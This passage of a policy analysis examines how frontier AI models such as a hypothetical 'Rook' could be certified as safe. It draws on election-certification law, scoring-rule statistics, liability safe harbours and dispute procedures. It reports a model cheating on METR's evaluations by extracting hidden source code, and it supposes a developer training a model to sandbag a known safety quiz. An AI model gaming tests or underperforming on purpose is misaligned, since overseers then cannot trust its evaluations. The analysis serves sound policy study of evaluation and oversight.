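Thousands of local officials certify results before any votes reach Congress, and their duty is also ministerial. State laws have treated certification this way for more than a century, according to Protect Democracy's *Election Certification Processes and Guardrails* (2026). In *Certification and Non-Discretion* (2024), Miller and Wilder argue that early courts and legislatures deliberately made the duty ministerial because discretion had given officials opportunities for fraud.

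In June 2022, all three commissioners of Otero County, New Mexico, voted not to certify a primary election because they distrusted the county's voting machines. The county clerk had found no discrepancy in the results and recommended certification. The New Mexico Secretary of State's *Emergency Verified Petition for Writ of Mandamus* (2022), filed the next day, asked the state's Supreme Court to compel the commissioners to sign.

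State law gave the commissioners a window of six to ten days after the election. According to the petition, their only discretionary power was to summon a precinct's officials to correct an error or omission in its returns. Even then, they had to process all the correct returns on time. Anyone with doubts about the result could seek a recount or contest the election through separate procedures.

The court granted the petition a day later and gave the commissioners until Friday 17 June to certify the results, as KOB's *New Mexico Supreme Court issues writ of mandamus against Otero County Commission* (2022) reports. They did so by two votes to one, according to Democracy Docket's *New Mexico Otero County Certification Challenge*, and the dispute ended after four days.

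The commissioners may have been sincere, but under the law that didn't matter. This is easier to defend for an election than for a safety assessment, because an election certificate means so little. The R Street Institute's *Election Certification* describes it as a sign that the tally is complete, not an endorsement of the result or an investigation of irregularities. Most people who saw a safety certificate for Rook would assume that someone had investigated.

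A duty to sign also needs someone to enforce it. R Street counts more than 30 officials who have refused to certify elections since 2020, and the Brennan Center's *Election Certification* (2025) found that such efforts continued throughout the 2024 election cycle. The duty worked in Otero County because a court was willing to act within a day.

### Applying the election rules to Rook

A safety assessment could borrow five devices from these laws:

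| Device | In elections | In an assessment of Rook |
|---|---|---|
| Rules fixed before the result | State law as it stood before election day | Tests, limits and scoring as they stood before anyone tried them on Rook |
| Deadline | In New Mexico, six to ten days after the vote | For example, 60 to 90 days after Corvid supplies the model and its records |
| Default | Congress counts without the electors a state failed to appoint | No certificate |
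| Duty to sign | Certify unless the returns contain a specific error | Sign if Rook passes, refuse if it fails |
| Disputes sent to someone else | Recounts, contests and a three-judge court | A reviewer separate from the certifier |

Setting the rules early enough is harder for an AI model than for an election. Nobody knows the result of an election before people vote, but Corvid tests Rook throughout its training and may know how it will score months before the certifier does. If the rules could still change then, Corvid would know which changes to lobby for. The rules should probably be frozen when Corvid begins the final stage of training.

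Certification should have an earliest date as well as a deadline, as in New Mexico, so that Corvid cannot rush the certifier into approving Rook before a launch. The clock should start only when Corvid has supplied everything on a fixed list. Otherwise Corvid could hold back the most awkward records until day 89. The certifier could return an incomplete file for correction, much as the commissioners could summon a precinct's officials, but would have to continue with the rest.

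#### If no certificate issues in time

A default may favour one side, which gives that side a reason to cause delay. In a US presidential election, a majority is normally 270 of the 538 electoral votes. Suppose one candidate has 268 votes, her rival has 260, and the rival has won the last state, which has 10. If that state certifies its electors, the rival wins by 270 to 268. If it appoints no electors, the total falls to 528 and a majority to 265, so the first candidate wins. An official who supports the first candidate could therefore hand her the election by failing to certify, unless a court intervened.

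Defaults can also harm people who had no part in the delay. When the board of Cochise County, Arizona, refused to certify its results in 2022, the state was due to finish its count without the county's 47,000 votes. Miller and Wilder report that the board certified the results 90 minutes after a judge ordered it to.

Until the certifier decides, a new model should have no certificate and, if the law makes release depend on one, should not be released. Release can usually wait because customers can keep using last year's model, whereas a country needs a president by a certain day. If silence counted as approval, the developer would gain by cooperating slowly, and a nervous certifier could approve the model without putting its name to the decision.

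This default lets a slow certifier block a good model. The scheme could make a late certifier give up its fee and pass its file to another certifier. Corvid could also ask a court to compel a decision, though this would achieve less than the order in Otero County. The New Mexico court could order the commissioners to approve because they had nothing left to judge. If Rook's assessment still required judgment, a court could sensibly order the certifier to decide by Friday, but should leave it free to refuse certification.

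Renewals need a different default. If Rook's certificate expires because the certifier is late, hospitals that already rely on Rook should not lose access to it overnight. One automatic 30-day extension seems reasonable, provided nobody has reported a new danger. Security fixes might go ahead without waiting for the certifier, since delay would leave a known flaw open. But Corvid would then be tempted to describe every update as a security fix.

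#### If the certifier must sign but has doubts

The duty to sign is the hardest device to transfer to AI certification. Suppose the certifier's rules use only Corvid's pathogen quiz, which Rook passes, but a tester running the quiz notices that Rook can guide an amateur through a failed laboratory procedure. The certifier would have to sign anyway, just as the Otero commissioners had to sign despite their doubts about the machines.

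In an election, those doubts can go to a recount or a court. An AI scheme needs a similar outlet, or the duty would force an honest certifier to mislead the public. The certifier could sign a statement that Rook had passed version 4 of the standard and, on the same day, send the tester's finding to a body that can suspend the certificate. Certifying that Rook "passed version 4", rather than that it is "safe", keeps the statement true despite the tester's finding.

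Congress's one-fifth rule probably matters less here. It stops a couple of members out of 535 from holding up the count, but only a handful of parties are likely to challenge Rook's certificate. Requiring each to identify a specific rule the certifier broke would filter out weak objections better than counting signatures.

### Who writes the scoring rule

Assessing a model's risk takes more judgment than counting votes. Florida's officials had to interpret half-punched ballots in 2000, but most ballots are clear, and everybody agrees that the candidate with more votes should win. People don't agree on how often a model should be allowed to give dangerous help. If the certifier only applies a limit, whoever chose that limit has made most of the decision.

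Similarly, the 2022 election reform leaves the vice president almost nothing to decide, but Kate Hamilton's *State Implementation of the Electoral Count Reform Act* (2023) points out that the reform's success depends on the states and localities that run elections. An AI scheme could leave its certifier just as little to decide and still produce a biased verdict if Corvid had chosen the limit with Rook in mind.

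The scoring rule matters as much as the limit. Suppose Rook's safeguards are allowed to let through at most 1% of forbidden requests. The certifier tries 300 such requests and one gets through, which is 0.33%, so Rook passes.

But Rook may have been lucky. A more cautious certifier would ask how high the true failure rate could be without making this result very surprising. The usual method finds the rate *p* at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing one failure or none:

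(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ + 300*p*(1 − *p*)²⁹⁹ = 0.05

The one-sided 95% upper bound is about 1.6%, which is above 1%, so Rook fails. A statistician could defend either rule, and both use the same evidence.

With 300 trials, the cautious rule allows no failures at all, while the simple rule allows three. The choice between them determines which mistakes the scheme will make:

| True failure rate | Chance of passing on the simple rule | Chance of passing on the cautious rule |
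|---|---|---|
| 0.33%, a third of the limit | 98% | 37% |
| 2%, twice the limit | 15% | 0.2% |

The cautious rule rejects most models that are well within the limit, and the simple rule passes roughly one in seven models with failure rates twice the limit. The simple rule gets much worse if Corvid can keep retaking the test, because a model with a true failure rate of 2% would have nearly an even chance of passing at least once in four attempts. The rules must therefore also set the number of attempts.

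More trials would resolve most of this. With 3,000, both rules would almost always pass the better model and fail the worse one. That is practical if a computer can grade each answer, but not if each trial requires an amateur to spend two days in a laboratory. Michigan automatically recounts a state senate election decided by 75 votes or fewer (Protect Democracy, 2026). A certifier could likewise start with 300 trials and be required to run 3,000 whenever the two rules disagree.

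Both calculations assume that the 300 requests resemble the ones Rook will receive. An attacker keeps trying until something works, and no formula can correct for testing only requests that attackers would never use.

### One model, several scores

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating:

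| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the lowest figure would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an older model. Under a legal limit of 24 hours, Sol would have passed if the certifier used the point estimate from METR's standard scoring rule. It would have failed on the upper end of that estimate's interval, and under both of the other scoring rules.

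METR had a standard rule before it tested Sol. A certifier with a ministerial duty would have applied the rule, written down 11.3 hours and signed. METR instead concluded that none of the three numbers was robust. It used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to judge that Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. This seems better than signing for a number METR did not believe, but it made the decision less independent because OpenAI had supplied the other scores.

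The case suggests that a scheme needs a third verdict, "no valid result", alongside pass and fail. But this verdict can bring discretion back. Under the old election law, a state legislature could choose electors as it pleased if the state's election had "failed to make a choice". After losing Wisconsin in 2020, Trump asked a federal judge to find the election so corrupt that the legislature should decide how to appoint the electors. The 2022 reform removed that provision. To limit that discretion, an AI scheme should define in advance what makes a test invalid, such as when different ways of scoring cheating put the model on different sides of the limit. After an invalid test, the default would apply until the certifier ran a better one.

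#### The ARC-AGI-3 dispute

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple puzzle games whose rules the player must work out. To play, an AI model needs a harness, the software that shows it the game, passes on its moves and controls what it can remember. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the official leaderboard did not allow custom harnesses at launch because the organizers wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not its engineers'. They had some evidence for this concern, since Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-built harness scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

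OpenAI objected to the scoring in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each time. As the game went on, Sol could also no longer see its oldest moves. It scored 13.3% on the public games, but 38.3% when OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and summarize its history, as it can in OpenAI's own products.

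When GPT-6 Astra came out, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for it: 62.7% on the standard harness and 99.9% on one that used OpenAI's memory features. On the second harness, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning setting turned off. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, considers both harnesses useful because the standard one compares models under the same conditions and the other shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it.

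OpenAI had a fair point about how people use its models, but in a safety assessment its incentives would be reversed. A developer wants a high score on a puzzle benchmark but a low one on a test of dangerous ability, so it would have reason to defend the plain harness and could cite ARC Prize's arguments about fair comparison. If a law treated any score above 80% as dangerous, Astra would be well below the limit on one harness and well above it on the other. A test of dangerous ability should use the strongest harness an attacker could plausibly obtain. METR's standard rule on cheating has a similar problem. It counts a cheating attempt as a failure, which makes a model look less capable even when the cheating took considerable skill.

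People also quoted Astra's score without saying which harness had produced it. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many, including The Next Web itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes ARC Prize's president as saying that Astra was more efficient than its human baseline on 96% of levels, but the quotation omits that this was on the harness with OpenAI's features. A safety certificate should state the scoring rule next to the verdict, where it would be harder to leave out.

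ARC Prize used the same post to reveal Astra's results and to announce that it would report both scores from then on, so an outsider can't tell from the post whether it made that choice before or after seeing the results. This does little harm on a leaderboard that shows both scores with clear labels. A certifier with a single pass mark would have had to choose one harness, and the losing side would have suspected that the results had influenced the choice.

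### When fixed rules go stale

The main objection to fixed rules is that developers learn how to pass them and the rules go out of date as models improve. If Corvid knows that the certifier will use the 300-question quiz, it can train Rook to do badly on those questions without reducing Rook's laboratory skills. Models can also change faster than rule-makers expect. When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, every frontier model scored below 1%. In September, Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, so a limit that seemed far out of reach in spring could have been obsolete by autumn.

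Even a careful organization can fail to keep its rules up to date. In November, ARC Prize's testing policy still capped the cost of a single run on its semi-private games at $10,000, yet ARC Prize had listed costs of between $17,332 and $49,791 for Astra. The cap may have been obsolete, or narrower than its wording suggests. This discrepancy hardly matters on a research leaderboard, but if a certificate worth billions had been at stake, a rival's lawyers would have argued that the test was void.

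The Committee for Justice, an advocacy group, takes the objection further in an essay. It argues that testing cannot turn an evolving system into something a government can certify as simply "safe", and should instead help developers find and correct faults. This is a good argument against a certificate that says only "safe", but a weaker one against a certificate that names the version, the tests and an expiry date, because that certificate does not cover what the system later becomes.

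The best reply to the objection is that rule-makers can revise the rules between assessments, but not during one. States may rewrite their election laws at any time before election day. ARC Prize releases a new version of its benchmark roughly every year, partly because old puzzles gradually leak. A scheme can also set its method in advance while keeping the questions secret. Before Corvid submitted Rook, the certifier would give a sealed copy of the questions to a third party, so that the certifier could later prove it had not replaced them with easier or harder ones.

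Elections share a common date, but frontier developers release models all year round, so any revision to the standard will fall in the middle of someone's assessment. Each model would have to be certified under the rules that applied when its assessment closed to changes. Two models released in the same week might then hold certificates under different versions of the standard, and a developer that expected stricter rules would hurry to lock in the old ones. The scheme could limit this by making locked-in rules expire after, say, nine months.

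How much discretion to remove depends on what is being certified. A certifier may need almost no discretion to certify compliance, or to determine whether a threshold has been crossed once somebody has set the limit and the scoring rule. Deciding whether Corvid's framework is adequate requires judgment, because the certifier is assessing the quality of the rules themselves. A scheme can still fix the deadline for that decision, the evidence the certifier must consider and the form of its reasons.

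If Corvid writes the framework, it should also have to give advance notice of changes. Suppose Rook scores 74% on the quiz, and Corvid raises its limit from 70% to 75% the following week. A certifier that checked only compliance would have to approve Rook under the new limit. If Corvid had to give six months' notice, the new limit would not apply to Rook unless Corvid delayed the launch.

The reply is least convincing when a serious danger appears halfway through an assessment. On a strict reading, the certifier would finish the old tests, sign Rook's certificate and recommend a laboratory trial for the next model. Few people would accept that if Rook could help an amateur make a weapon. The body that receives the tester's warning therefore needs the power to suspend the certificate in an emergency, giving written reasons, for perhaps 60 days at most. During that time, the rule-makers would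 have to adopt a new test that applied to every model of similar ability, so that they could not use the emergency to single out Corvid. This power would restore some discretion, and if the body used it on every third model, developers would reasonably conclude that certification no longer depended on the fixed rules.

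## Deciding what a certificate is worth in court

Even if a certifier has no choice about when to sign, lawmakers still have to decide how its certificate affects a lawsuit. A liability safe harbour is a rule that protects a certified company from some or all liability.

### One lawsuit, five legal effects

Suppose a licensed IVO certifies Corvid's model Rook without a laboratory trial. A man with no scientific training then makes a toxin with Rook's help and seriously injures 40 people in an office building. They sue Corvid for $200 million, arguing that a careful company would have run the trial, discovered what Rook could do and blocked it.

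The certificate could affect their case in five ways, from weakest to strongest:

1. No effect: the jury never hears about the certificate.
2. Admissible evidence: the jury hears about it and gives it whatever weight it likes.
3. Rebuttable presumption: the court assumes that Corvid took reasonable care unless the victims bring enough evidence to the contrary.
4. Affirmative defence: if Corvid proves that it held a valid certificate, it wins even if it was careless, apart from any stated exceptions.
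5. Immunity: the victims have no claim, and the court can dismiss the case before they see any of Corvid's internal documents.

Suppose also that, before release, there was a 10% chance of such an attack, and that a $6 million laboratory trial would have led to a fix that prevented it. The chances of losing in this table are invented, but a real case would probably put them in the same order:

| Legal effect | Chance that Corvid loses | Average payout after an attack | Worth spending to prevent the attack | What the certificate saves Corvid |
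|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | $100 million | $10 million | Nothing |
| Admissible evidence | 40% | $80 million | $8 million | $2 million |
| Rebuttable presumption | 25% | $50 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| Affirmative defence | 5% | $10 million | $1 million | $9 million |
| Immunity | 0% | Nothing | Nothing | $10 million |

If Corvid cared only about this lawsuit, it would pay for the $6 million trial in the first two rows and skip it in the other three. Preventing the attack is worth $20 million on average to the people it would injure, so Corvid has too little reason to be careful even in the first row. A real company would also worry about its reputation, so it would probably spend something even under immunity.

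The last column measures the certifier's power. Corvid would accept up to $2 million in fees and paperwork for a certificate that a jury may ignore, and up to $10 million for one that ends the case. The certifier also takes over Corvid's decision about whether to run the laboratory trial. In the bottom three rows, the trial takes place only if the certifier insists on it.

### How California dropped its shield

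Successive versions of California's SB 813 have covered nearly this whole range. The March 2025 version would have had the state's Attorney General designate private certifiers, then called multistakeholder regulatory organizations. A certificate in force at the time of an injury would have given the model's developer, and businesses that used the model, an affirmative defence to claims for personal injury or property damage, except claims of intentional misconduct. The Senate Judiciary Committee's April 2025 analysis calls this "civil immunity", which is legally imprecise but close to the practical effect.

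The committee gave the example of a company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could recover nothing from the company or the developer. The committee also feared that businesses would avoid looking for dangers in certified products, because they might lose their defence if they knew of one.

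The Consumer Attorneys of California objected that courts could already take a certifier's standards into account, and that victims should not lose their rights if those standards were poor. A coalition of civil society groups pointed out that the shield would hold even while a certifier was withdrawing its certificate. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade group, objected for other reasons: they thought that terms such as "heightened care" were too vague and that the bill gave industry too small a role in the certifying bodies.

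Supporters, including a group of academics, replied that expert bodies could keep up with AI better than traditional agencies and that legal clarity would encourage people to adopt AI. But the bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier itself and told the committee that only a handful of organizations would probably qualify. It was asking the state to attach valuable legal protection to certificates that it might issue.

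The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption of due care that protected only developers. Victims could overcome it with any admissible evidence that the court found contradicted it. This presumption was probably much weaker than the one in the table. People who sue for negligence must already prove carelessness, so a presumption that disappears when they offer contrary evidence adds little. Corvid's chance of losing might have stayed near 40%.

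By January 2026 the bill no longer included the presumption either. A Senate floor analysis from that month lists no liability clause in the new version and does not explain its removal. The committee's objections account for the first retreat and may have prompted the second, since the consumer lawyers and civil society groups still opposed the bill. TechNet now complained that the bill "lacks clear incentives". The complaint was reasonable, because a developer that gains no legal protection has less reason to volunteer for an assessment.

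A later amendment added a weaker clause. Under the final text, which GovBuddy reproduces, an audit that follows a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. Failing to meet a standard cannot by itself make a company liable, although victims could presumably still cite the failure in their case.

The clause does not require that a designated IVO perform the audit or that the result be favourable. According to the versions on CalMatters, an earlier draft referred to an audit "on the system or model", but the final text omits those words. Corvid could therefore tell a jury about an audit of its internal controls even if nobody had tested Rook. The victims' lawyer could explain that the audit was not a test of Rook, and the jury could give it no weight.

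It is also unclear which standards count. Under an earlier draft, a state commission would have published them, but the final law only requires a state agency to "identify and consider" existing standards while it writes its criteria for IVOs. The agency has until January 2028 to do this, so courts may not have to interpret the phrase for some time.

The governor signed SB 813, but the proposed liability shield failed. The chaptered text, which is the official version filed after a bill becomes law, confirms the signing. AI Frontiers nevertheless writes that the bill "failed this session", and the summary above GovBuddy's copy still describes the abandoned commission.

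Connecticut's pilot gives certified companies more legal protection than California does. According to AI Frontiers, approval by one of the pilot's IVOs would help a company in court but not shield it entirely. That could mean anything from favourable evidence to a strong presumption, and in Corvid's case the difference would be worth about $3 million. Partial protection seems sensible for an experiment, because victims can still win if the IVOs turn out to be careless. The pilot should also show within a couple of years whether that protection is enough to attract volunteers.

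### Immunity for the certifier

The FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would protect the certifier instead of the developer. Corvid would remain liable under ordinary state law, but a licensed IVO would be immune from claims for losses caused when a catastrophic risk materializes. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage.

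The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's wilful misconduct. Victims must prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual civil one, which requires only that a claim be more likely true than false. The bill borrows its definition of wilful misconduct from a federal law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. Under that definition, an IVO must have intentionally acted for a wrongful purpose, known that it had no justification, and disregarded an obvious risk that was very likely to outweigh any benefit.

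The victims also cannot demand the IVO's documents until the IVO has had a chance to seek dismissal and the court has ruled on any such request. Without those documents, they may struggle to show what the IVO knew or intended. An IVO that met its obligations under the bill and followed the government's guidance cannot be guilty of wilful misconduct.

An IVO that skipped Rook's laboratory trial out of laziness would therefore be safe from a lawsuit over a catastrophe. An IVO that lied about the trial would also be safe if the result was a $5 billion cyberattack that injured nobody. The bill forbids IVOs from knowingly making material misrepresentations, but its fines for breaking the assessment rules apply only to developers. The government's main sanction against a dishonest IVO would be to revoke its licence.

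On the more natural reading of the threshold, an IVO is oddly more exposed in court after a moderate accident than after a disaster. If the toxin injured 40 people, they could try to sue the IVO for negligence under state law, but if it injured 51, they would have to prove wilful misconduct. The IVO's lawyers might argue that the wilful misconduct standard also applies to the smaller attack, because it too was a catastrophic risk coming true, only with fewer victims than expected.

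Immunity may reduce an IVO's care less than this suggests. Suppose an IVO with $50 million of assets can skip a $2 million test that would cut the chance of a $10 billion disaster by 1 in 1,000. The test is worth $10 million to the public. Even with full liability, the IVO, like an insurer, cannot lose more than it owns, so skipping the test would cost it only $50,000 on average. Immunity removes an incentive that was already far too small to make the IVO run the test. For disasters this large, a government has to rely mainly on inspecting the IVO's work.

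There is also a good reason to limit an IVO's liability. Few firms would take the job if one mistake could bankrupt them. Courts have worried about this for other certifiers. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court refused to let a lender sue an accounting firm for ordinary negligence in certifying a borrower's balance sheet, fearing that a single slip would expose accountants to claims of any size from any number of people. But it let the lender's fraud claim proceed, and reasoned that gross negligence could be evidence of fraud.

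The FRONTIER Act protects IVOs much more than that. The breast-implant maker PIP was insolvent by the time its victims sought compensation, so many of them sued its certifier, TÜV Rheinland, which a French appeal court found negligent in 2021. Under the Act, if a disaster bankrupted Corvid, victims of a careless IVO would have nobody left to sue. Congress could make IVOs liable for gross negligence up to a limit they could insure against, such as ten times their fee.

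### Whether to shield the developer

The argument for a liability safe harbour starts with hindsight bias in juries. After an attack, a developer's failure to run a laboratory trial looks like an obvious mistake, but it may have looked much less obvious before release. In a 1995 experiment, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people whether a city should pay for a precaution against floods. About a quarter of those who judged beforehand thought it should, while more than half of those who learned that a flood had happened thought the city had been negligent not to take the precaution. A certifier who decides before release avoids this bias, and a developer that knows the certifier's requirements can plan to meet them.

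A safe harbour can also make a developer safer than lawsuits alone would. Suppose the $6 million trial would only halve the chance of an attack, from 10% to 5%. It would still prevent $10 million of harm on average, but Corvid would not run it, because doing so would save the company only $5 million in liability. If a strict IVO offered a strong presumption in return for the trial, Corvid would probably volunteer, because it would pay $6 million and expect $2.5 million of remaining liability, compared with $10 million if it did nothing. If the certificate counted only as admissible evidence, the incentive would be too weak, because the trial and the remaining liability would also total $10 million, before the IVO's fee.

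The main argument against a safe harbour is that the certifier's error becomes the victims' loss. The strength of this objection depends on how strict the certifier is. Continuing with the same numbers, this is how much harm the victims can expect to suffer without compensation if Corvid gets a certificate from an IVO that requires the trial, or from one that doesn't:

| Legal effect | Strict IVO | Lenient IVO |
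|---|---|---|
| Rebuttable presumption | $7.5 million | $15 million |
| Affirmative defence | $9.5 million | $19 million |
| Immunity | $10 million | $20 million |

With no certificate, the figure is $10 million. A presumption based on a strict IVO's certificate leaves the victims clearly better off, because the drop in attacks outweighs their poorer chances in court. Immunity based on a strict IVO's certificate leaves them as well off as they would be with no certificate, and any form of protection based on a lenient IVO's certificate leaves them worse off.

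A strong liability shield also makes lenient IVOs more attractive. In the earlier case where the trial prevents the attack entirely, choosing a strict IVO costs Corvid $6 million for the trial. If a certificate is only admissible evidence, a lenient IVO leaves Corvid with $8 million of expected liability, so it prefers the strict one. If the certificate is an affirmative defence, the lenient IVO leaves only $1 million of expected liability, and Corvid saves $5 million by choosing it. The Senate Judiciary Committee feared this kind of race to the bottom when it reviewed SB 813.

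Supporters of a shield could answer that victims don't have to depend on lawsuits. Since the late 1980s, the United States has limited lawsuits against makers of childhood vaccines and compensated injured people from a fund financed by a tax on each dose. Certified AI developers could pay into a similar fund. This would work best for moderate accidents, since no realistic fund could cover a $10 trillion disaster. It would also do little to make Corvid careful unless its contributions rose with the danger of its models, which somebody would have to measure.

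Another answer is to make the protection conditional. It could end as soon as the developer learns of a serious danger the certifier missed, which would deal with the committee's self-driving example. But that rule would also give Corvid a reason not to look for dangers, so the condition should cover those a reasonable developer would have found. A jury would then have to decide what was reasonable, which brings back some of the uncertainty the protection was supposed to remove.

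A new scheme should probably offer at most a rebuttable presumption, and only for a certificate of adequacy from an IVO that the developer did not choose. A compliance certificate should count as evidence that Corvid followed its own rules. That may help Corvid in court, but it shouldn't shift the burden of proof onto the people Corvid injured. If lawmakers can't guarantee a strict certifier, California's clause is safer, even though it may attract few volunteers.

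### Twenty-five years of children's privacy certificates

An American privacy law has tested some of these arguments. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 restricts how websites and apps collect data from children under 13. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency that enforces the law, can approve private certification programmes. If a company follows an approved programme's guidelines, the FTC treats it as complying with the agency's own rule. A company that holds a certificate but ignores the guidelines does not get this protection.

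The certifiers' record is poor. TRUSTe ran one of the approved programmes and also sold more general privacy seals. In 2014 the FTC accused it of skipping more than 1,000 annual re-checks of companies that held its seals, and TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle. In 2017 it paid New York $100,000 after the state's attorney general found that it had failed to check children's websites properly for tracking software. In 2021 the FTC removed a programme from its approved list for the first time, after FTC staff had warned the operator, Aristotle, that it might not be monitoring its members well enough.

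Research on certified companies is not encouraging either. In 2011, the economist Benjamin Edelman reported that websites with TRUSTe's general seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The seal probably appealed most to sites that needed to look respectable. In 2018, Irwin Reyes and colleagues tested 5,855 children's Android apps and found no clear sign that the certified ones protected privacy better than the rest.

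The children's privacy example supports the worry about lenient certifiers more than the worry about victims losing compensation. Families cannot sue under that law, so its safe harbour protected companies only from regulators and took no compensation from anyone. An AI safe harbour could cost injured people millions, so repeating the same mistakes would be riskier.

The scheme also attracted few volunteers. Only a small minority of the apps that Reyes and colleagues tested had a certificate. Perhaps the FTC brought so few cases that most app makers saw little risk of enforcement. If so, a safe harbour for AI would work best where developers already face a serious risk of liability. In 2025, over two decades after the scheme began, the FTC tightened its rule to make programmes publish lists of their members and report more about how they discipline them. An AI scheme could require this from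 the start.

### Protecting people who test models without permission

Outside researchers also ask for a "safe harbour", but they mean protection from the developer. Suppose a graduate student uses an ordinary customer account to discover that Rook can guide an amateur through a failed laboratory procedure. Her tests may have broken Corvid's terms of use, so Corvid could close her account or sue her. She might also worry about anti-hacking laws.

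In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies make two promises to people who test models in good faith and disclose flaws responsibly. A legal safe harbour would protect researchers from lawsuits, and a technical one would protect them from losing their accounts. Without the technical one, a researcher could lose her account and be unable to finish her tests, even if nobody sued her.

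Unlike a liability safe harbour, this protection takes nothing from victims and may help them. If the student had reported her discovery before the attack, the 40 injured people could use her report to show that Corvid should have known of the danger. Developers may be wary of the protection for that reason, but an early report would also give them a chance to fix the problem before an attack.

A more serious objection is that an attacker could claim to be a researcher. The promises could therefore apply only to people who report a flaw privately to the developer, stop testing once they have shown that it exists, and withhold details that would help someone exploit it. These conditions would not catch every impostor, but someone who planned to use Rook for an attack would be unlikely to tell Corvid about the flaw.

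Existing US protection is patchy. Since 2022, the Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. But a company can still sue, and testing a model's answers about toxins may not count as security research. The FRONTIER Act would let the public report a "critical safety incident" confidentially, but its definition of that term does not cover a dangerous ability that nobody has used yet. The bill also would not protect the student from Corvid. Until a law does, an IVO could require Corvid to make both of Longpre's promises before certifying Rook.

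## Resolving a dispute over a certificate

The graduate student who discovers that Rook can guide an amateur through a failed laboratory procedure has good reason to doubt Rook's certificate, and Corvid would have good reason to object if an IVO refused to certify Rook because of a botched test. A fair scheme would provide a hearing for both complaints, but the rules written so far help Corvid far more than the student.

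By the end of November 2026, nobody seems to have formally decided a dispute over a frontier model's certificate, so the procedures for settling one are untested on frontier AI. Hardly any such certificates have been issued. When OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute reached opposite findings about GPT-6 Astra, each simply published its own. The FRONTIER Act is still a bill, and in September its author was hoping for a committee hearing in November (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). California has until January 2028 to set the criteria for its IVOs.

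### From written reasons to a court

Complaints are cheapest to resolve if they start with the people who know the file and go to outsiders only when that fails. A workable scheme might have five steps:

| Step | Who may use it, and by when | Question to decide | Use of Rook meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasons | Everyone gets them with the verdict | None yet | The verdict applies |
| Reply to the certifier | Corvid or anyone with evidence, within 14 days of the verdict or of finding the evidence | Is a fact wrong or missing? | The verdict applies |
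| Second look by staff who did not decide | The same people, within 14 days of the certifier's answer | Is the verdict right? | Reviewers may allow or suspend particular uses |
| Outside panel | The same people, within 30 days of the second look | Did the certifier break a rule or make a clear mistake? | The panel may allow or suspend particular uses |
| Court | Anyone with a legal right to sue, within 60 days of the panel's decision | Was the decision lawful and reasonable? | The panel's decision applies unless the court suspends it |

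The certifier should give reasons for approvals as well as refusals, because an outsider can't challenge an approval without knowing what it was based on. A refusal that cites only "inadequate safeguards" is too vague. If the certifier writes instead that the safeguards failed to block 9 of 300 forbidden requests when the limit was 3, Corvid can decide whether to fix the safeguards or dispute the count.

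A reply from Corvid is enough to correct simple errors, such as a test on the wrong version of Rook. But Corvid could also use the reply to privately persuade the certifier to soften its wording. Keeping the original draft on file and listing every change made after the reply would let a later reviewer see whether that had happened.

The European Patent Office has a useful rule for who reviews a disputed decision. When someone opposes a patent the office has granted, three examiners normally decide. At least two must be new to the case, and an examiner who worked on the original decision cannot chair. The panel can therefore include someone who knows the file without letting that person control the outcome.

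The standard of review, meaning the question reviewers must answer, can matter as much as who the reviewers are. Reviewers who ask whether the verdict is right may replace an honest judgment with their own. If they ask only whether the certifier made a clear mistake, they will let most honest judgments stand, along with some poor ones. Courts usually have to defer on technical matters because judges have no better way to estimate Rook's danger than the certifier had.

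### After an adverse report under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, sets a calendar for very large developers. Suppose Corvid's revenue has grown enough for it to need an IVO, and on 1 March the IVO reports that Rook's safeguards are inadequate. These are the latest dates for each step:

| Date | What happens | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The IVO submits its report | Corvid and the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official |
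| 15 March | Corvid describes the fixes it has made or intends to make | The IVO |
| 22 March | The IVO gives a signed opinion on whether the fixes are adequate | Corvid |
| 31 March | Corvid sends a post-assessment report that includes the opinion | The Under Secretary |
| 31 March | Corvid publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the original report | The public |

This timetable for fixing problems gives Corvid no real appeal. Corvid has to describe how it will carry out the IVO's recommendations, but the bill provides no place to argue that the IVO was wrong. If Corvid put that argument in its description anyway, the IVO would be judging an objection to its own work, and no clause lets Corvid ask anyone else to review the opinion.

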